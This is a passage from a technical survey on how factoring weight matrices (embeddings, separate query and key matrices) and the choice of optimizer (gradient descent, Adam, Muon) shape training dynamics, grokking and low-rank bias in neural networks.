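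In a ReLU network with an embedding, a hidden layer and an output layer, the gradient for the embedding contains the weights of both later layers as factors, and this holds exactly. When those weights are small, the output layer can learn much faster than the embedding. The network might therefore fit its training pairs before it has learned useful representations of the numbers.

### Does the embedding cause the delay?

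AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025) blame the embedding more directly in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*. They argue that its coupling with the first layer, the other factor of the product, creates saddle points and slows learning. They add that when a batch doesn't contain a number, that number's embedding receives no gradient, but weight decay still shrinks it.

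The main evidence comes from networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97 with and without an embedding. With an embedding, the network fitted the training data for both addition and multiplication but generalized only after a delay. The network without an embedding generalized immediately on addition but never on multiplication.

The network without an embedding receives its input in a very different form, however. It gets four plain numbers: a, b, and two constants that stand for the operation and the equals sign. Plain numbers make addition easy. Let s = a + b, and give the network three ReLU units with the values s, ReLU(s − 96) and ReLU(s − 97). The last two differ by 1 when s is at least 97 and by 0 otherwise, so

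r = s − 97 · (ReLU(s − 96) − ReLU(s − 97))

is the correct remainder. Giving each possible answer c the score 2cr − c² makes c = r the winner. An embedding removes this shortcut, since it starts with an arbitrary vector for each number and the network has to learn from the examples how they relate.

The multiplication results support the same conclusion. Apart from zero, multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the numbers relabelled, as AlQuabeh and colleagues explain, so the two tasks are almost identical for a network with an embedding. If removing a factor were what made addition fast, it should have made multiplication fast too. But multiplication failed completely, so much of the speed on addition must come from the numerical input.

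A fair control would use one-hot inputs, which represent each number by a vector with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so they carry no information about which numbers are close. A first layer applied directly to these inputs is a single matrix. Adding an embedding before it turns that matrix into a product, which is redundant with this study's 99 tokens and embedding width of 128. The extra factor would be the cause of the delay if the delay disappeared in the one-hot network, but could not be necessary for it if the delay remained.

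Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, ran the one-hot half of this control. They trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 512 on a quarter of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with four fixed ways of representing the numbers:

| Input | Generalization |
|---|---|
| One-hot | Delayed, then sudden |
| Vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model | Delayed, then sudden |
| Binary digits | Gradual |
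| Sines and cosines of 7 frequencies | Together with fitting |

The one-hot network groks with no embedding matrix in front of its first layer. The delay remained even when the starting scale, learning rate and weight decay were chosen by a search for the fastest generalization. Grokking therefore does not require a redundant embedding. In this experiment, the delay is predicted by whether the input already contains structure that suits the task.

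An embedding may still lengthen the delay. Xu, Ni and colleagues also trained a network with an embedding of width 128 on the same task, and it grokked too, but they tuned its settings separately, so the two delays are not comparable. Measuring the effect of the factor would require training both networks with the same starting product and the same settings, and then retuning each. None of these studies does that.

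AlQuabeh and colleagues respond to the one-hot result by noting that the first layer then acts as a learned embedding. That is reasonable, but a ReLU separates this layer from the next matrix, so the two no longer form a linear product. Read this way, their explanation applies to any network with two trainable layers in a row and doesn't depend specifically on a redundant factorization.

Their interventions are more informative than the comparison without embeddings. Networks grokked much sooner on four arithmetic datasets when the embedding's learning rate was ten times that of the other weights. Choosing training pairs so that every number appeared equally often also helped when batches were small, but hardly at all when they were larger than 512. Choosing pairs unevenly led to poor generalization, but it also changed which facts the network was trained on, so it doesn't isolate the effect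 of rare updates. The results support the view that the embedding learns too slowly, but they don't show whether this is because it is part of a product.

Xu, Ni and colleagues shortened the delay by adding a factor. They first trained a very small network and took its trained embedding A, which had only 4 numbers per symbol. They then gave a larger network the embedding AB, where B started at random and both factors remained trainable. The larger network generalized with almost no delay. For an eight-layer transformer, total computing time fell about fivefold, including the time spent training the small network.

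An ablation suggests that the information in A mattered more than the factorization itself, including the low rank that the inner width of 4 imposed on AB. When A was taken from different stages of the small network's training, the form of the product stayed the same, but the large network did well only if the small one had already begun to generalize.

### Rank and balance during grokking

If weight decay makes a network generalize by removing unneeded modes, rank should fall at about the time test accuracy rises. A drop in rank is plausible for modular addition, because networks that have learned this task represent numbers with waves of a few frequencies, and each frequency needs only two dimensions.

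Tan and colleagues measured stable rank in a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 113 with weight decay between 0.6 and 1, and found that it declined late in training. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 2 for a matrix with two equal nonzero singular values, and 1.01 if the second is a tenth of the first. Xu, Vardi and Safran describe similar observations from 2024 by Yunis and colleagues, in which the test loss dropped just as the weight matrices began to show low rank.

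AlQuabeh and colleagues tracked the embedding and the first layer separately. The first layer's rank fell while the network was fitting its data, stayed level, then fell again around when the network generalized. The embedding's rank hardly changed. The rank of their product declined in all three training setups they compared, but with the higher embedding learning rate it kept changing after the network had generalized. They conclude that rank alone does not explain when grokking begins.

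These measurements don't establish that a fall in rank causes generalization, because weight decay lowers rank whether or not a network is about to generalize. A stronger test would keep the rank high while weight decay continues, or force it down early, and check whether generalization comes later or earlier to match. The 10×10 experiment comes closest to this because its error consists of the unneeded modes, but it is a linear problem with a target of known low rank.

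The balance between layers also affects when a network generalizes. Kunin and colleagues shortened grokking on modular arithmetic by starting a network with small weights overall but larger ones in its later layers. Tan and colleagues' chain-rule result suggests that this works because larger weights in the later layers give the embedding larger gradients, so it lags less behind the output layer. Raising the embedding's learning rate has a similar effect more directly. Both changes speed up the early layers relative to the later ones without adding or removing a factor.

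Gradient size alone may not explain the speed-up that AlQuabeh and colleagues measured, though. They trained with Adam, which largely cancels differences in gradient size between layers.

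## Separate and merged query and key matrices

Zhang and colleagues trained attention with merged and with separate query and key matrices on a task simple enough that they could tell which algorithm the model was running at each point in training. At each loss plateau they saw with separate matrices, the model was using a different regression method.

### In-context linear regression with linear attention

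Each prompt contains N examples of an unknown linear function, followed by a query input x_q. An example consists of an input xₙ with D entries and its output yₙ = w·xₙ. Every prompt has its own random vector w, so the model has to infer w from the examples. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Λ. The eigenvectors of Λ are the directions along which the inputs vary independently, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Training minimizes the squared error of the model's prediction for x_q.

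Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each value by its raw score. A head with score matrix U and value weight v gives example n the score xₙᵀUx_q and the value vyₙ. Averaging over the examples gives

(1/N) Σₙ vyₙ · xₙᵀUx_q = v · βᵀUx_q

where β is the average of yₙxₙ over the prompt. (This assumes that the other entries of the attention matrices start at zero, in which case they stay there on this task.) With several heads, the two parameterizations are

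merged: prediction = Σᵢ vᵢ · βᵀUᵢx_q

separate: prediction = Σᵢ vᵢ · βᵀkᵢqᵢᵀx_q

The separate heads here have head dimension 1, so their key and query matrices are single vectors kᵢ and qᵢ. Both models compute βᵀMx_q for some D×D matrix M. One merged head can produce any M, but each separate head adds only a rank-one matrix to M, so the separate model needs at least D heads to express the same functions.

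Even the merged model contains a product, because the value weight vᵢ multiplies Uᵢ. The experiment therefore compares two factors with three.

### The merged model learns in one drop

The merged model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of x_q. These products are cubic functions of the numbers in the prompt. The first layer's weights are the flattened matrices Uᵢ, and the second layer's weights are the value weights vᵢ.

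Training can stop only where all weights are zero or where the loss is at its global minimum. If the weights start small, the loss stays on a plateau for a time of about ln(1/w₀)/‖Λ²‖, where w₀ is the starting norm of each layer, and then drops once. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with D = 4 and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, ‖Λ²‖ is 0.188, so a starting norm of 0.01 gives a plateau of about 24 time units.

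The loss drops only once because the network has a single output. Its product matrix is M written as one long row, and a row has only one mode. The singular values of M as a D×D matrix do not separately affect training. Near zero, the negative gradient for M is Λ², so M first grows as a multiple of Λ², with all four directions growing at the same relative rate. M then turns toward its final value, which is close to Λ⁻¹ for long prompts.

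### The separate model learns one direction at a time

With separate vectors, 2^D different functions are fixed points, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ, so the example has 16. When training starts from small weights, it visits only five of these, adding eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

The equations for a single head explain the order. While the weights are small, they change at the rates

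dk/dt = vΛ²q,  dq/dt = vΛ²k,  dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q

The parts of k and q along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow at the relative rate vλ², so the strongest direction soon dominates. One head grows along this direction until it fits it, and the direction then disappears from the gradient. The next strongest direction then dominates in the heads that are still small. This is the same process as greedy low-rank learning.

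Each drop lowers the loss by roughly the eigenvalue of the new direction. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives these plateaus for the example:

| Directions learned | Loss with 31 examples per prompt | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In simulations with 31 examples per prompt and four heads, the loss followed this staircase from six random starts. The timing of the later drops varied more between runs because it depends on the size of the remaining heads. The paper proves that the 2^D functions are fixed points, but it supports the order in which training visits them with an approximation that closely matches the simulations. The approximation assumes that each head lines up exactly with one eigenvector.

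A head that starts with value weight v₀ takes about 1/(λ²v₀) time units to learn its direction. If two heads start with the same value weight, the one learning the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 therefore takes 16 times as long as the one learning the direction with eigenvalue 0.4. With v₀ = 0.01, the first plateau lasts about 625 time units. As in the earlier comparison of three factors with two, shrinking the starting weights tenfold makes this plateau ten times as long but adds only about 12 time units to the merged model's plateau.

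### What each model computes when training stops

On the plateau after m drops, the separate model performs approximate principal component regression, using only the query's components along the m strongest directions of the input distribution. Suppose the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, the prompt's function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and every entry of the query is 1. For long prompts, the model's average prediction is 1 after the first drop, then 2, 3, and finally the correct 4. After the last drop, the model uses every component, which amounts to ordinary least squares. The merged model converges to the same solution.

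The merged model also learns strong directions before weak ones, but the periods in which it learns them overlap more. The next table shows the share of each direction's correct contribution that each model has learned, from the strongest direction to the weakest. It compares the models at equal loss, again for very long prompts. The merged model's values come from solving its gradient-flow equation from a very small initialization.

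| Loss | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 42%, 20%, 6%, 1% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 89%, 52%, 19%, 2% |

A merged model stopped partway through its drop in loss therefore shrinks the weaker directions instead of discarding them. Its loss also never levels off during the drop, while the separate model can spend most of its training on plateaus.

The factorization mainly changes the path training takes, and it changes the final function only if training stops early. Stopping early is a real possibility when the eigenvalues differ widely. If they fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the formula for rank-one heads implies that the 64th direction takes 4,096 times as long to learn as the first.

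Whether this counts as a change of algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means. Statisticians treat principal component regression and least squares as different methods, and the two methods give different answers. But the model performs the same steps at every stage. It forms β, multiplies it by a fixed matrix M and takes the dot product with the query. Only M changes between stages, gaining one rank with each drop.

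The model also uses principal components stored in its weights, which reflect the covariance of the training inputs, rather than computing them from the prompt. If all inputs in a new prompt were twice as large as in training, β would be four times as large relative to w. The fully trained model's predictions would then be about four times too large, while those of actual least squares would still be right.

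After convergence, the heads add up to the same M in both models, but each model divides M among them differently. In the separate model, each head handles one eigenvector, so deleting a head removes one direction from the regression. In the merged model, the conservation law for neighbouring layers makes all heads nearly parallel when the starting weights are small. Deleting a head then shrinks the prediction by the same proportion in every direction.

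### Head dimension, starting size and softmax

The long staircase depends on the heads having dimension 1. In a head of dimension R, one value weight multiplies R pairs of key and query vectors. Once the first pair has made the value weight grow, the other pairs in that head receive larger gradients and learn quickly. A long plateau appears only after every R directions, when a new head starts from small weights.

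Zhang and colleagues tested this with D = 8 and nine heads. With R = 1, the loss had eight plateaus, and with R = 2 it had four long ones. With R = 4 it had two long ones, one at the start and one after the model had learned four directions. At the other drops, the loss paused briefly or not at all. By the same rule, heads with R = 8 have only the initial plateau.

Heads with R = D are the ones whose key and query matrices form a redundant factorization of a full score matrix, and most of the staircase disappears for these heads. The long plateaus therefore come largely from dividing attention among many small heads, each with its own value weight. Ordinary transformers divide attention this way, usually with the number of heads times the head dimension equal to the model's width.

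Equal eigenvalues don't always remove the plateaus. With eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs with R = 1 still paused between learning two equally strong directions because the heads had started at different sizes. Other runs didn't pause there.

Larger starting weights shorten every plateau, and with the largest ones the researchers tried, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially in both models. Intermediate sizes gave a mixture of the two shapes, which they say resembles loss curves seen in practice. The stages also depend on the optimizer. Muon, which gives the modes of an update similar strength, can remove them.

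The contrast remained with softmax. With D = 4, the loss of the merged model fell in one drop, while the loss of the separate model with R = 1 fell in several, with much slower progress in between. This comparison is less controlled than the linear one because the softmax models also differ in what they can express.

### Which token softmax attention learns to select

The regression task determines M completely given enough training data. In other tasks, many score matrices fit the data, and the parameterization can affect which one training approaches. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a case with a single softmax head and two classes.

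They fix the value and output weights, so each token has a fixed score for the correct label, and train only the attention. The head's output is a weighted average of these scores, so the loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the highest-scoring token, which they call the optimal token. Softmax puts all the attention on one token only in the limit of infinitely large attention scores. The trained weights therefore grow without bound, as they do under logistic loss, and the relevant result is the direction they approach.

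Let W be the score matrix, so that a token x receives the attention score xᵀWz from the query z. Consider the matrices that give the optimal token of every training sequence a lead of at least 1 over the other tokens. The theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues then says:

- A merged W approaches the direction of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm.
- With separate factors, the product approaches a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, subject to any limit on rank from the head dimension.

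The familiar 2×2 matrix shows how this can change a prediction. Suppose the optimal token is always (1, 1). In the first training sequence, the query is (1, 0) and the other tokens are (0, 1) and (1, 0). For (1, 1) to score at least 1 higher than the other tokens, both entries in the first column of W must be at least 1. In the second sequence, the query is (0, 1) and the only other token is (0, 1), so the upper right entry must also be at least 1. The lower right entry is unconstrained, so its value depends on which norm is minimized. Minimizing the Frobenius norm sets it to 0, and minimizing the nuclear norm sets it to 1.

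In a new sequence with the query (0, 1) and the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0), the difference between the two tokens' attention scores equals the unconstrained entry. The merged solution divides its attention equally between the tokens. The separate solution gives (1, 1) the higher score, and as the weights grow, nearly all the attention goes to that token.

The theorem concerns the weights with the lowest loss under a limit on their norm, as that limit grows, so it doesn't directly describe gradient descent. For separate factors, the limit applies to the sum of their squared norms, and the nuclear norm follows from the same identity as under weight decay. For a merged matrix, Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove that gradient descent approaches the predicted direction under further conditions. Gradient descent can instead approach a locally optimal direction that selects the wrong tokens.

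Their evidence about gradient descent on separate factors is experimental. In an example with two sequences of five tokens, the product of the factors moved toward the nuclear-norm solution. On random problems, both the separate and merged forms selected the optimal tokens more often as the number of dimensions grew, approaching 100% of runs.

In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove their main theorem for gradient flow on separate key and query matrices that are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of W is then a product of two numbers, as in a diagonal linear network. If W starts at zero and its direction converges, the limiting direction is that of a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among diagonal matrices that meet the margin condition. The proof assumes that the starting loss is low enough and that all the non-optimal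 tokens in a sequence score equally. Unlike in regression, the factors don't have to start small, because they grow without limit.

As in regression with diagonal networks, minimizing the nuclear norm favours solutions that use few input coordinates, while minimizing the Frobenius norm tends to spread the weight over more of them.

Sheen and colleagues extend the theorem to full matrices under much stricter assumptions. Across sequences, the optimal tokens must be perpendicular to each other, and so must the queries. Each query must also be parallel to its optimal token, the other tokens must come in symmetric pairs, and the starting factors must line up with the data. Under these conditions, each training sequence constrains a separate mode of W, and the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the smallest Frobenius norm. The extension therefore confirms the nuclear-norm result, but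 only the diagonal theorem shows a difference between separate and merged training.

A low-rank score matrix doesn't prove that a model was trained with separate query and key matrices. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that the separate and merged solutions both have rank at most equal to the number of training sequences. In large models, weight decay also pushes the query-key product toward low rank, so measurements on trained models can't isolate the implicit bias of separate training.

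### Different attention patterns at the same loss

The value and output matrices also form a product, and training them separately affects what the query-key matrix learns. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained four one-layer softmax models, one for each combination of merged or separate query-key and value-output matrices. The factors are full-width, so all four models can express the same functions.

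The task was to predict the next token in sequences from four classes. Each class had ten tokens of its own, which revealed the answer, and all classes shared ten others, which did not. The researchers trained every model until its loss was below 0.001, then measured how much attention went to the informative tokens. Both models with a merged output-value matrix attended mostly to those tokens. The model with both products factored often predicted correctly while putting little attention on them.

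A second experiment helps explain why. The researchers fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the output-value weights. With separate output and value factors, the loss came close to zero even when that share was only 20%, and raising the share much beyond 40% made little difference. A merged output-value matrix learned more slowly, so raising the share kept lowering the loss. Separate output-value factors can therefore learn to use weak attention before the query-key weights strengthen it.

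Raising the learning rate of the query-key weights sharpened attention in all four models without lowering accuracy. The researchers found related effects on three language datasets covering hate speech, subject-verb agreement and question answering. Much of the difference between the parameterizations therefore comes from how fast the two products learn relative to each other, which an ordinary learning rate can also change.

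Vashisht and Ramaswamy go further, describing factored training as close to merged training with a learning rate that rises over time. This can explain the balance between the two products but not the order of the modes within each one, because a single learning rate can't change that order.

### Small and large training sets

*Spin glass model of in-context learning* reports that separate query and key matrices have an advantage over a merged matrix when there is little training data. The experiments used full-width matrices trained on in-context regression with D = 20, prompts of 100 examples, and no weight decay. The advantage appeared with 120 training prompts, fewer than the 400 entries of a 20×20 matrix. With 720 prompts, the only advantage of separate matrices was reaching low test error slightly sooner.

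Low rank doesn't easily explain the advantage with little data. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so the correct score matrix is the identity, which has full rank. Neither model recovered that structure from 120 prompts. The starting weights may contribute to the advantage, since training a single matrix without weight decay never changes the parts that the data leave undetermined.

The training curves of the two forms were also similar, and neither showed the staircase that Zhang and colleagues describe. This is consistent with their analysis, because three conditions here each weaken or remove the stages: the eigenvalues are all equal, the head has full width, and the value matrix is fixed at the identity.

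### Theories that merge the matrices

Theorists often merge the query and key matrices because this makes the equations much simpler. Zhang and colleagues cite twenty theoretical papers that do so. The spin-glass paper defends the choice with the matching weights after training on ample data. This is a good defence for a theory of the fully trained model, but it doesn't cover small training sets, early stopping or tasks that many different score matrices can solve.

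Claims about sudden learning need the most care. Lavie and colleagues predict that a merged softmax head abruptly gains the ability to copy the preceding token as the amount of training data grows. In their example, this happens at about 300 training sequences, and the results of training with Adam agreed with the theory. They justify merging the matrices because, before training, wide models with separate and merged matrices have the same distribution of attention scores. Their work supports a jump as the amount of data increases, but it doesn't establish how many times the loss drops during a training run, which is where the two forms differ most in linear attention.

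Merging also removes the slow start that occurs when both factors are small and each slows the other's growth. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) studies transformers that start from small weights with separate query and key matrices. In its analysis, the value and feed-forward weights grow first while the query and key matrices stay small. The query and key matrices become active later, and their rank then collapses. A merged version could start changing its attention earlier, while the other weights are still growing.

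Some theorists now treat separate query and key matrices as the main case. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) does this in its analysis of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for solutions where small weight changes barely raise the loss. An appendix treats the merged form as a simpler case, with similar results for early training.

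If a theory still needs the merged form, a simulation with separate matrices can show whether its conclusions still hold. The heads should be wide enough to express the same functions as the merged form, and the learning rates of the query-key and output-value weights should be retuned for each form. Repeating the simulation with smaller heads would then show which effects come from factoring the score matrix and which come from dividing attention among heads.

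## How the choice of optimizer changes the effect

Under gradient descent, a product learns its strong modes first because the gradient of each factor contains the other factor. This explanation depends on weights moving in proportion to their gradients. But Adam, long the default optimizer in deep learning, and Muon, which DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models use, rescale the gradient before applying it.

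In a single mode with two equal factors a and b, σ = ab. Gradient descent's multiplier is 2σ because b acts twice, scaling both the gradient with respect to a and the effect of a change in a on σ. If an optimizer ignores the size of the gradient and moves both factors at a fixed speed, b acts only once, and σ grows at the rate 2√σ (or N·σ^(1−1/N) with N factors). This rate doesn't depend on the size of the loss gradient with respect to σ.

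### A strong and a weak mode

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Theorists often approximate Adam by sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

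Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the matrix's recent gradients, keeps the singular directions of that average, and sets its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. If the average has a singular value of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon's step is about equally large in both.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified Muon without momentum that equalizes the singular values exactly. For two factors that start near zero and line up with the target, they show that σ(t) = min(t², s), a result they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. The table gives how long a strong and a weak mode take to reach half their targets when both start at 0.01, as in the earlier comparison of one, two and three factors.

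| Training | Time for s = 1 | Time for s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one matrix | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gradient descent, two factors | 2.30 | 7.36 |
| Simplified Muon, one matrix | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Simplified Muon, two factors | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Times can be compared only within a row, because the unit of time differs between optimizers. With two factors, simplified Muon has already finished learning the weak mode when the strong mode is half learned, while gradient descent has barely started learning the weak mode by then. Sign descent gives the same times as simplified Muon if the factors are diagonal. For full matrices, Adam rescales entries rather than modes, so no such simple formula exists.

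### The missing entry under Muon

This difference changes the final answer for the 2×2 matrix whose three known entries are 1. Let p be the remaining error in the top-left entry and q the error in each of the other two known entries. The negative gradient has rows (p, q) and (q, 0). Setting both its singular values to 1 gives a multiple of the matrix with rows (p/2, q) and (q, −p/2), so each step that raises the top-left entry lowers the missing entry w by the same amount.

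With very small steps, a single matrix that starts at zero therefore ends at w = −1. Two factors that start near zero follow the same path. Both singular values of the resulting matrix are 1.41, so the two modes are equally strong. For the new input (1, 1), a model trained with simplified Muon predicts (2, 0) with or without factors. In this example, factorization changes the solution only under gradient descent.

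### Attention heads that learn together

Linear attention with separate query and key vectors learns one direction at a time under gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that it learns all the directions together under simplified Muon, if the weights start out tiny and the heads already point along different eigenvectors. The key, query and value weights of each head grow at the same constant speed, so their product grows as the cube of training time until the head has fitted its direction.

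For long prompts, the time to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3) under Muon and 1/λ² under gradient descent. In the earlier example with eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1, the weakest direction takes 1.6 times as long as the strongest, instead of 16 times. If the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 64th direction takes 4 times as long as the first, instead of 4,096 times. The heads also learned together in simulations without the alignment assumption. With 20 heads and only two directions to learn, gradient descent used as many heads as the task needed, while Muon used all of them.

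Dragutinović and colleagues then built tasks in which learning everything at once might hurt. In the first, a linear network translated between seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 with its own vectors, and all sources shared a 64×64 hidden layer. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 source pairs. Networks trained with minibatch gradient descent (SGD) and simplified Muon both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network was also correct on the other 35. Its hidden layer had approximately rank 4, the rank of the shared task, while the Muon network's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

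Under gradient descent, a shared solution grows faster than separate solutions for individual training pairs because every pair contributes to the shared solution's gradient. Equalizing the singular values removes this advantage.

In the second task, a two-layer softmax transformer without feed-forward layers had to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip, such as +3 or −1. After training on the skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD model predicted sequences with the unseen skip −2 nearly as well as those with skip 2. The Muon, Adam and AdamW models did poorly on skip −2. AdamW did better when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head after another, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. The improvement supports the idea that the order of learning matters.

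However, SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers used cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, or reduced the head dimension from 12 to 8 or 4. Ordinary language models combine several of these features, so the experiment shows a possible disadvantage of Muon but provides little evidence of how often it affects large models.

Learning the strongest feature first can also be harmful. In a third experiment, a convolutional network classified handwritten digits in images where the position of one pixel also revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the handwritten digit and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD relied on the pixel first, and Muon did better.

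### Rotated factors under Adam

Inserting a rotation and its inverse between two factors leaves their product unchanged. If two training runs start from factors that differ only by such a rotation, their products stay equal at every step under gradient descent or Muon. Under Adam, the products generally differ after a single step, because Adam rescales each entry separately and a rotation mixes the entries.

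*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* tests how the choice of optimizer affects the low-rank bias. Nine optimizers each trained a redundant two-factor product to recover a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from random measurements, without weight decay. All nine fitted the measurements, but the five that rescale each parameter's update separately, including Adam, recovered the matrix less accurately than the other four. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 of the true matrix's norm across learning rates spanning a factor of 100.

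Two modified versions of Adam help explain the failure. One shares a single scale among all entries in each row of a factor, which restores the rotation symmetry but still allows rows to move at different relative speeds. The other uses one scale for all entries of both factors. Effective rank is again the exponential of the entropy.

| Scales in Adam | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
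| One per entry | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One per row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One in total | 0.201 | 5.4 |

By this measure, the broken symmetry accounts for about 30% of the difference in error, and the uneven step sizes account for the rest. The uneven step sizes also make Adam faster. The version with a single scale needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

Respecting the symmetry does not guarantee a low-rank solution. One optimizer in the paper respects the symmetry but speeds up weak modes, and its error of 0.61 was worse than Adam's. A sign-based method with momentum, which does not respect the symmetry, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough over a long run. Adam does not always erase the effect of depth either. Huh and colleagues found that deeper linear networks also ended at lower effective rank when trained with Adam.

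Muon recovered the rank-3 matrix even more accurately than gradient descent, which seems at odds with Muon's answer of w = −1 in the 2×2 example. The learning rate partly explains this, because Muon recovered the matrix poorly at the rate that fitted the measurements fastest. The paper has no theorem that predicts the rank of Muon's solution. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the target also had many weak modes that together held more than about 4% of the target's squared norm.

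The same paper reports the effective rank of the change that training made to each head's query-key product in small transformers trained on addition modulo 47. The average was 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with the single-scale Adam and 17.1 with ordinary Adam. Adam therefore weakens the preference for low rank in attention too, though by less than in the matrix experiment.

### Rescaled factors under any standard optimizer

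Rescaling is a different symmetry, and even gradient descent is not invariant to it. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c leaves every attention score unchanged, but it makes the gradient for W_Q c times smaller and the gradient for W_K c times larger. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) studies how this affects later training.

A product of two numbers is enough to show the effect. Let f = ab with loss f²/2, and compare a start at (1, 1) with a start at (c, 1/c). Both give f = 1. The first Adam step lowers every weight by the learning rate η:

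from (1, 1): f = (1 − η)² = 1 − 2η + η²

from (c, 1/c): f = (c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²

Suppose f = ab and the loss is f²/2, and compare one training step from a = b = 1 with one from a = c, b = 1/c. Both starts give f = 1. Sign descent lowers each weight by η, so the new values of f differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). With η = 0.01 and c = 10, f falls to 0.980 from the first start and 0.899 from the second. With c = 1000, the second start gives f = −9.0, and the loss jumps from 0.5 to about 40. Gradient descent is even more sensitive to c, because the difference contains c² + 1/c² instead of c + 1/c. At c = 10, one step from the second start with the same η takes f to 0.

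To keep the two models equivalent, an optimizer would have to make the update of the enlarged weight c times larger, although its gradient is c times smaller. Kim proves that no standard optimizer does this, under three assumptions:

- The optimizer computes each matrix's update from that matrix's own gradients, apart from weight decay.
- Both models use the same learning rate.
- The update either scales as a fixed power of the gradients other than −1, or stays bounded as they approach zero.

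These assumptions cover gradient descent with or without momentum, Adam, AdamW and sign-based methods. The same argument applies to Muon, whose update ignores the gradient's overall size. A rule that combines the gradients of both matrices can be an exception to the theorem. So can AdamW if each weight has its own learning rate, weight decay and stabilizing constant, all adjusted to match the rescaling.

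Kim measured the effect in a language model with 123.8 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps, he copied the model, reset the optimizer, and rescaled pairs of matrices in the copies by factors that grew with depth. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. Yet after 5,000 more steps, the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unchanged model, a difference of 3.78 ± 0.42 across seven random seeds. When he gave the two matrices in each pair equal norms at the restart and every 50 steps afterward, the perplexity was 20.85, within 0.02 of the unchanged model's.

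These imposed rescalings are far larger than the imbalance that arises in ordinary training. In a 24-layer model that Kim also tested, the factor c reached about 100, which changed the norm ratio of a pair by a factor of about 10,000. Without an imposed rescaling, rebalancing made almost no difference in that model (0.025 ± 0.034 points worse). In the released Pythia 410M model, ordinary training made the query and key norms differ by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers.

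### Optimizer and parameterization as substitutes

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose an optimizer for the solutions it favours as well as for its speed. One of their examples replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where φ is the trainable number and α is greater than 1. Small weights then move slowly, which produces networks that tolerate heavy pruning.

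Training θ directly, with its gradient multiplied by a power of |θ|, has the same effect as the reparameterization. For small steps, the chain rule gives the multiplier α²|θ|^(2−2/α), which has the same exponent as the formula for α balanced factors. With ordinary Adam, the reparameterization loses much of its benefit because Adam enlarges the small gradients that would otherwise keep weights near zero.

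Pascanu and colleagues accept the objection that a reparameterization may achieve whatever a change of optimizer can, and they recommend exploring both. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) uses this equivalence by introducing new coordinates for attention, in which gradient descent matches a modified update of the original weights. In a small forecasting experiment, this method's test error was 98.1% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps.

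The effect is harder to predict in nonlinear networks, where equalizing the modes of each update doesn't always lead to higher-rank features. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of the digit dataset in turn. Shampoo, an optimizer closely related to Muon, produced hidden features with lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did from the same starting weights.

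### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers comparing factored and unfactored models need to tune the learning rate separately for each model and optimizer. Near σ = 1, a product of N balanced factors moves about N times as fast as a single matrix at the same learning rate, under both gradient descent and sign descent. They should also compare the models at the same training loss, since a model that has fitted less of the data can look better than it is.

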